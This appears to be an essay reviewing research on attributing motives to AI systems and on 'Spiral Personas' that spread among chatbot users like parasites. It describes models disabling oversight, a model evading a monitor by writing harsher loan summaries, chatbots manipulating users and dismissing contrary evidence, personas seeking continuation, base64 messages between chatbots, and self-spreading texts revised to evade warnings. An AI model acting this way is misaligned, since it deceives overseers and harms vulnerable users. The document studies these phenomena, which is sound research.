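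The psychologist Herb Terrace also hoped to show that an ape could use language, but he recorded every interaction with his chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suggested that apes simply produced signs for things they liked until they got what they wanted. Nobody had ruled out that explanation, because earlier researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and had not said what they would expect to see if apes could not use language.

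Summerfield and colleagues ask AI researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions, state their theories more clearly and avoid unwarranted mental language. They don't claim that AI systems can't scheme, and they see the possible danger as a reason for better methods. Their comparison with Nim, whose trainers had supplied his answers, fits some experiments well. In one they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that its developers had a different aim. If the model then disables an oversight mechanism, it may be scheming, but it is also doing roughly what it was told.

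The DeepMind experiment avoids several of these faults. The team stated an ordinary explanation, changed the instructions to test it, and included a condition in which the goals did not conflict. They could also run 1,000 trials of each version, which made it much less tempting to rely on a memorable transcript.

Even a well-controlled experiment may not show whether a system acts for a reason or merely reacts to a trigger. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) illustrate the problem with animals in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A stick insect deceives birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog that whines at the door may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. To find out, they suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If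 it keeps whining, its behaviour probably does not depend on what the owner believes.

Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model trained to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of some nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might only have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for certain applicants. They think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say it would take further investigation to tell.

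They also argue that beliefs and intentions are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. We know independently of the experiment that a dog needs food and company, just as we know that a fluke needs a sheep from the fluke's life cycle. We have no such list of needs for a language model. Its developers know what they rewarded, but CoinRun shows that the system may pursue something else. A language model can also play a character on request, so a deceptive reply may show only that the prompt seemed to call for a deceptive character. Biologists often ask whether a behaviour is innate or learned, and Smith and colleagues note that this distinction has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

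Marks and colleagues would answer that we do have outside knowledge of the character, though not of the network, because the character comes from human writing and we know a lot about people. This helps if the character governs the behaviour, which is the point in dispute. The character's origin in human writing also makes the attribution harder to check, because a model trained on that writing will talk as though it had human motives whether or not those motives predict what it does.

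In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the resulting illusion "linguistic pareidolia". Pareidolia is seeing something like a face in a cloud, and they think fluent text gives a similar impression of a mind. Even an ordinary verb can add to the illusion, because "ChatGPT says" presents the program as a speaker. They recommend judging each attributed capacity separately on the evidence for it, rather than rejecting every psychological description. Someone could then say that a program pursues a goal without implying that it understands or feels anything.

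Avoiding goals altogether would also have a disadvantage. According to the follow-up post on behavioural selection, a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. Researchers who describe only the behaviour they have seen cannot express that difference, and they would be least prepared for the situations they most want to predict.

Unlike parasitologists, who can't rerun the evolution of a fluke, AI developers can rerun training with one thing changed, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a few levels. Retraining a large language model from the beginning is expensive, but a little extra training can push an existing one towards a chosen aim. Researchers could do this with several models, then ask a second team that doesn't know the aims to predict from each model's ordinary behaviour how it will respond to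 a shutdown order. Smith and colleagues warn that the motives of specially trained models are about as hard to establish as those of any others. The second team should therefore get credit for predicting what the models do, even if it names a different aim from the one the first team intended.

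## AI personas described as parasites

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes chatbots as if they were parasites. It is about the characters, or *personas*, that chatbots play. Some of these personas claimed to have awakened, and their users then did a great deal of work for them, including helping other people awaken more personas.

Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because their writing constantly mentions spirals as a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth. She found almost no such personas from before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A typical user announced that the chatbot had come to life and posted a long manifesto in its name. Posts about the user's earlier interests then became rarer, and the chatbot wrote more and more of the account's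 posts.

Users passed the personas on in several ways. A *seed* is a short prompt meant to bring out a Spiral Persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. A *spore* is a fuller set of notes defining one persona, so that a user can revive it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Users also set up forums, and many published manifestos, hoping developers would train future models on them. In one case, users relayed messages between two chatbots that had switched to base64, an encoding few people can read, so the users probably no longer knew what they were passing on.

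Lopez calls a persona a "parasite" only if it harms its user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and she thinks most of these personas do. An *emergent* parasite talks in a way that happens to make users spread it, while an *agentic* parasite spreads itself deliberately. Lopez thinks the emergent kind is the more likely explanation overall, although many cases look agentic to her.

The same posts fit both a persona that wants to continue existing and one that only repeats a successful pattern. The two descriptions would predict different behaviour if the persona had another way to continue. Lopez suggests that agentic personas might give up parasitism in exchange for computing time of their own. If so, a persona that wants to continue should stop asking its user to post once it has a secure way to continue, whereas one that only repeats a successful pattern should keep asking.

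### What a collection of posts can't show

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found few transcripts of the conversations behind the posts. The search is good evidence that the pattern exists, but it can't establish how common the pattern is, because people who talk to a persona privately leave no trace on Reddit. It is also weak evidence that the personas are alike, because Lopez considers certain alchemical symbols a good sign of a Spiral Persona, and cases identified partly by their symbols will tend to share them.

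Impressions of how often something happens can also change. In 2025, Lopez described users starting a project for their persona as "a very consistent development". Her later article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), puts this at about 30% of cases.

Without transcripts, we can't tell whether the chatbot led the user or the reverse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses transcripts, which include examples of both. One user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness. Another offered evidence against the chatbot's claims, but the chatbot dismissed it and then persuaded the user that they were in danger.

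It is also unclear how much, if at all, the personas spread. People who fall ill with the same symptoms may have infected each other, or they may have eaten at the same restaurant. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, because users complained that other people had stolen their insights. Most of those users were talking to the same model, which could have given them all the same ideas. CivAI reports that the behaviour usually appeared without a seed, and that GPT-4o takes up these themes with little encouragement. Anthropic found similar themes when its Claude models talked to themselves. If most cases begin this way, there have been few copied texts for selection to act on.

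OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 might have helped distinguish between these explanations. Removing a common source should stop new cases, whereas a contagious text could keep spreading on other models. By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez tracked had stopped posting about spirals. That fits a common source, but people abandon online interests for many reasons, and she had no comparison group. The withdrawal was also brief, because OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days after they protested (Fortune, 2026).

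### The spreading text as the parasite

In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas asked what we should expect to see if the comparison with parasites is right. The answer depends on which unit we treat as the parasite, as it did with the lancet fluke's brainworm. Lopez had treated the persona as the agent. Douglas thinks the *replicator*, the thing that multiplies, is the text or idea that passes between people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom.

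On this view, a persona's friendliness is no evidence that the replicator is harmless. Suppose a text leads chatbots to express sincere distress about being deleted, and users respond by posting the text everywhere and neglecting their own lives. The text spreads and harms the users, even though the persona intends no harm. Selection could even favour personas that seem to suffer, if their distress wins support. Working out which character a chatbot is playing, as the persona selection model suggests, therefore wouldn't be enough to judge the danger.

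One commenter on Lopez's post objected that calling the personas parasites ignores what their users believe. People who think a sentient being needs their help will naturally post on its behalf, the commenter argued, and we would learn little about Christians by describing them as hosts of a text that copies itself. Lopez replied that an ant infected with a fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. That is a fair defence of the word, but it doesn't answer the commenter's other point, that predicting which texts will spread requires knowing why people pass them on.

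### From the route to the amount of harm

A parasite that takes more from its host may multiply faster, but it may also lose the host sooner. Biologists therefore expect the way a parasite spreads to affect how much harm it does. Douglas applies this to four routes:

| Route | What the text needs from the user | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with a chatbot | To keep coming back | Low |
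| Posts that recruit other users | To function long enough to post | Higher |
| Manifestos that end up in training data | To upload the text | Highest of the routes that need a user |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No selection against it |

He expects texts to specialise, because one that suits a particular route will usually do worse on the others.

The third row needs a qualification, which an example with invented rates shows. Suppose a mild persona gets its user to upload one manifesto a week for a year, or 52 in all. A harmful one gets its user to upload five a week, but the user breaks down after eight weeks, having uploaded 40. The mild persona leaves more text behind, even though the manifestos stay online after the user has stopped. At seven a week, the harmful persona would leave 56, more than the mild one. So to predict the harm, we need to know how much faster a harmful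 persona makes people post, as well as the route.

A small amount of text may be enough to influence a model. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an eye condition that academics made up in 2024 and presented in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later cited the condition as real, though they might have found the papers through a web search rather than in training.

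*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) suggests a better test for personas. Its corpus contains 4,536 stories by 12 models, many in the voice of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Some prompts use Sydney's original instructions, while others rely on what the models learned about Sydney in training. Researchers could prompt models trained before and after 2025 for Spiral Personas in the same way.

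### How the predictions have fared

Douglas made four predictions. The table gives their status in early October 2026, among users and in experiments where AI agents passed texts to each other.

| Prediction | Among users | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strains develop for different routes | Failing so far | Untested |
| Features that help transmission persist, while imagery changes | Doubtful | Partly met |
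| Countermeasures lead to texts that evade them | Untested | Failed in one test |
| Harm divides into very mild and very severe cases | Untested | Untested |

Douglas expected distinct strains of persona within about a year and said this was probably the easiest prediction to prove wrong. If the phenomenon still looked about as uniform in late 2026, with the same dynamics, imagery and kind of user, he would count that as evidence against strong selection. If particular personas spread by several routes, that would count against using parasitology as a guide.

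The evidence so far leans against Douglas's prediction. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, from August 2026, reports that the material from many communities interested in AI sentience has started to converge in imagery and theme. Before Douglas made the prediction, Lopez had found that users often combined seeds, forums and manifestos aimed at training data. Neither source includes counts of the variants over time, so it is too early for a firm verdict. Douglas said that strains might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, but conceded that parasitology would still be a poor guide to what happens in that case.

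The experiments give better evidence on the second prediction. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model write texts instructing an agent to adopt a belief and pass it on. The agents met in pairs and afterwards kept only their files, not their memory of the conversation. The researchers followed the texts through up to ten such meetings.

Some texts kept spreading while their content changed. One began as a call for AI rights and became a practice of treating the next mind as real and asking it to do the same. Another began by promoting American dominance and came to be about the agents' own software. This supports Douglas's general idea that the features that get a text copied will outlast the rest. But he had listed advocacy for AI rights among the features he expected to survive, and it disappeared from the first text.

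The texts also often mentioned consciousness, persistence and resonance, much like the writing of Spiral Personas. Most of these themes came from the model and the wording of the request rather than from selection. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked the same model for new texts and applied no selection. Consciousness or persistence came up in 96% of the unselected texts and 99% of the selected ones, and resonance came up in 29% of the unselected texts and 22% of the selected ones. When they reworded the request to avoid hinting at such themes, the 96% fell to 53%.

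Texts without the themes spread somewhat less well on average, so the themes may help, though they could be by-products. The imagery that users have in common could likewise come from the models. Its persistence does not fit well with Douglas's expectation that spirals and symbols would change more readily than behaviour such as seeking continuity.

For the third prediction, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions, warning them about patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. The texts then hardly spread, even after the researchers revised them specifically to get past the warning. Warned agents often persuaded the other agent to remove the text from its files. With a longer search, the researchers might have found a text that worked. We have no comparable record of what happened among users when developers tried to suppress these personas.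 The coded messages that Lopez found could be early attempts at evasion, but they too came before the prediction.

Douglas was least sure about the fourth prediction, and testing it would require finding the mild cases, which seldom attract attention. The experiments cast doubt on a related claim, that selection does not act against harm to people once texts pass directly between AI systems. Harmful texts generally spread less well than benign ones. In the chains of paired meetings, no harmful ideology spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, though some did among agents running Gemini 3 Flash. A model that refuses harmful texts selects against them, and how strongly it does so depends on how developers trained it.

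### Redesign instead of blind selection

One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* pointed out that people and language models with a good idea of what persuades the target can improve a text directly, without waiting for chance variations and selection. A fluke, by contrast, can't work out why sheep failed to swallow its ant and try something else. The commenter thought this difference undermined many of Douglas's predictions, and Douglas had listed the same possibility among the ways the comparison might fail.

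There are signs of such redesign. Lopez says users and their chatbots tested seeds before spreading them. One of the coded messages she quotes in the CivAI article assigns someone the role of "Anchor Tester", whose first task is to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report what happens. The message also schedules posts on X, Reddit and Medium. Someone who plans this way can write for several routes at once, so redesign gives us less reason to expect specialised strains.

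A reply in the discussion argued that selection might still account for much of the personas' ability to spread. People developed useful ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, and a single AI system may likewise discover only a small part of what selection produces across many users and conversations. Selection can also produce results that nobody planned. For example, if developers learned to detect malicious intentions, the remaining personas might be sincere ones that happened to spread well.

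Evasion of countermeasures wouldn't be enough to distinguish evolution from planning, because a planner would also try to evade them. Douglas suggests looking at how any evasion developed, to see whether it resembles careful reasoning or evolution. That may be hard to judge afterwards. The texts in the agent experiments came from both, since a language model rewrote them after seeing which versions had spread best. Even so, they failed against the warning and on a simulated social network. Researchers could separate the two processes by having a model revise one set of texts with full knowledge of earlier failures, changing another set at random, and giving both the same number of trials.
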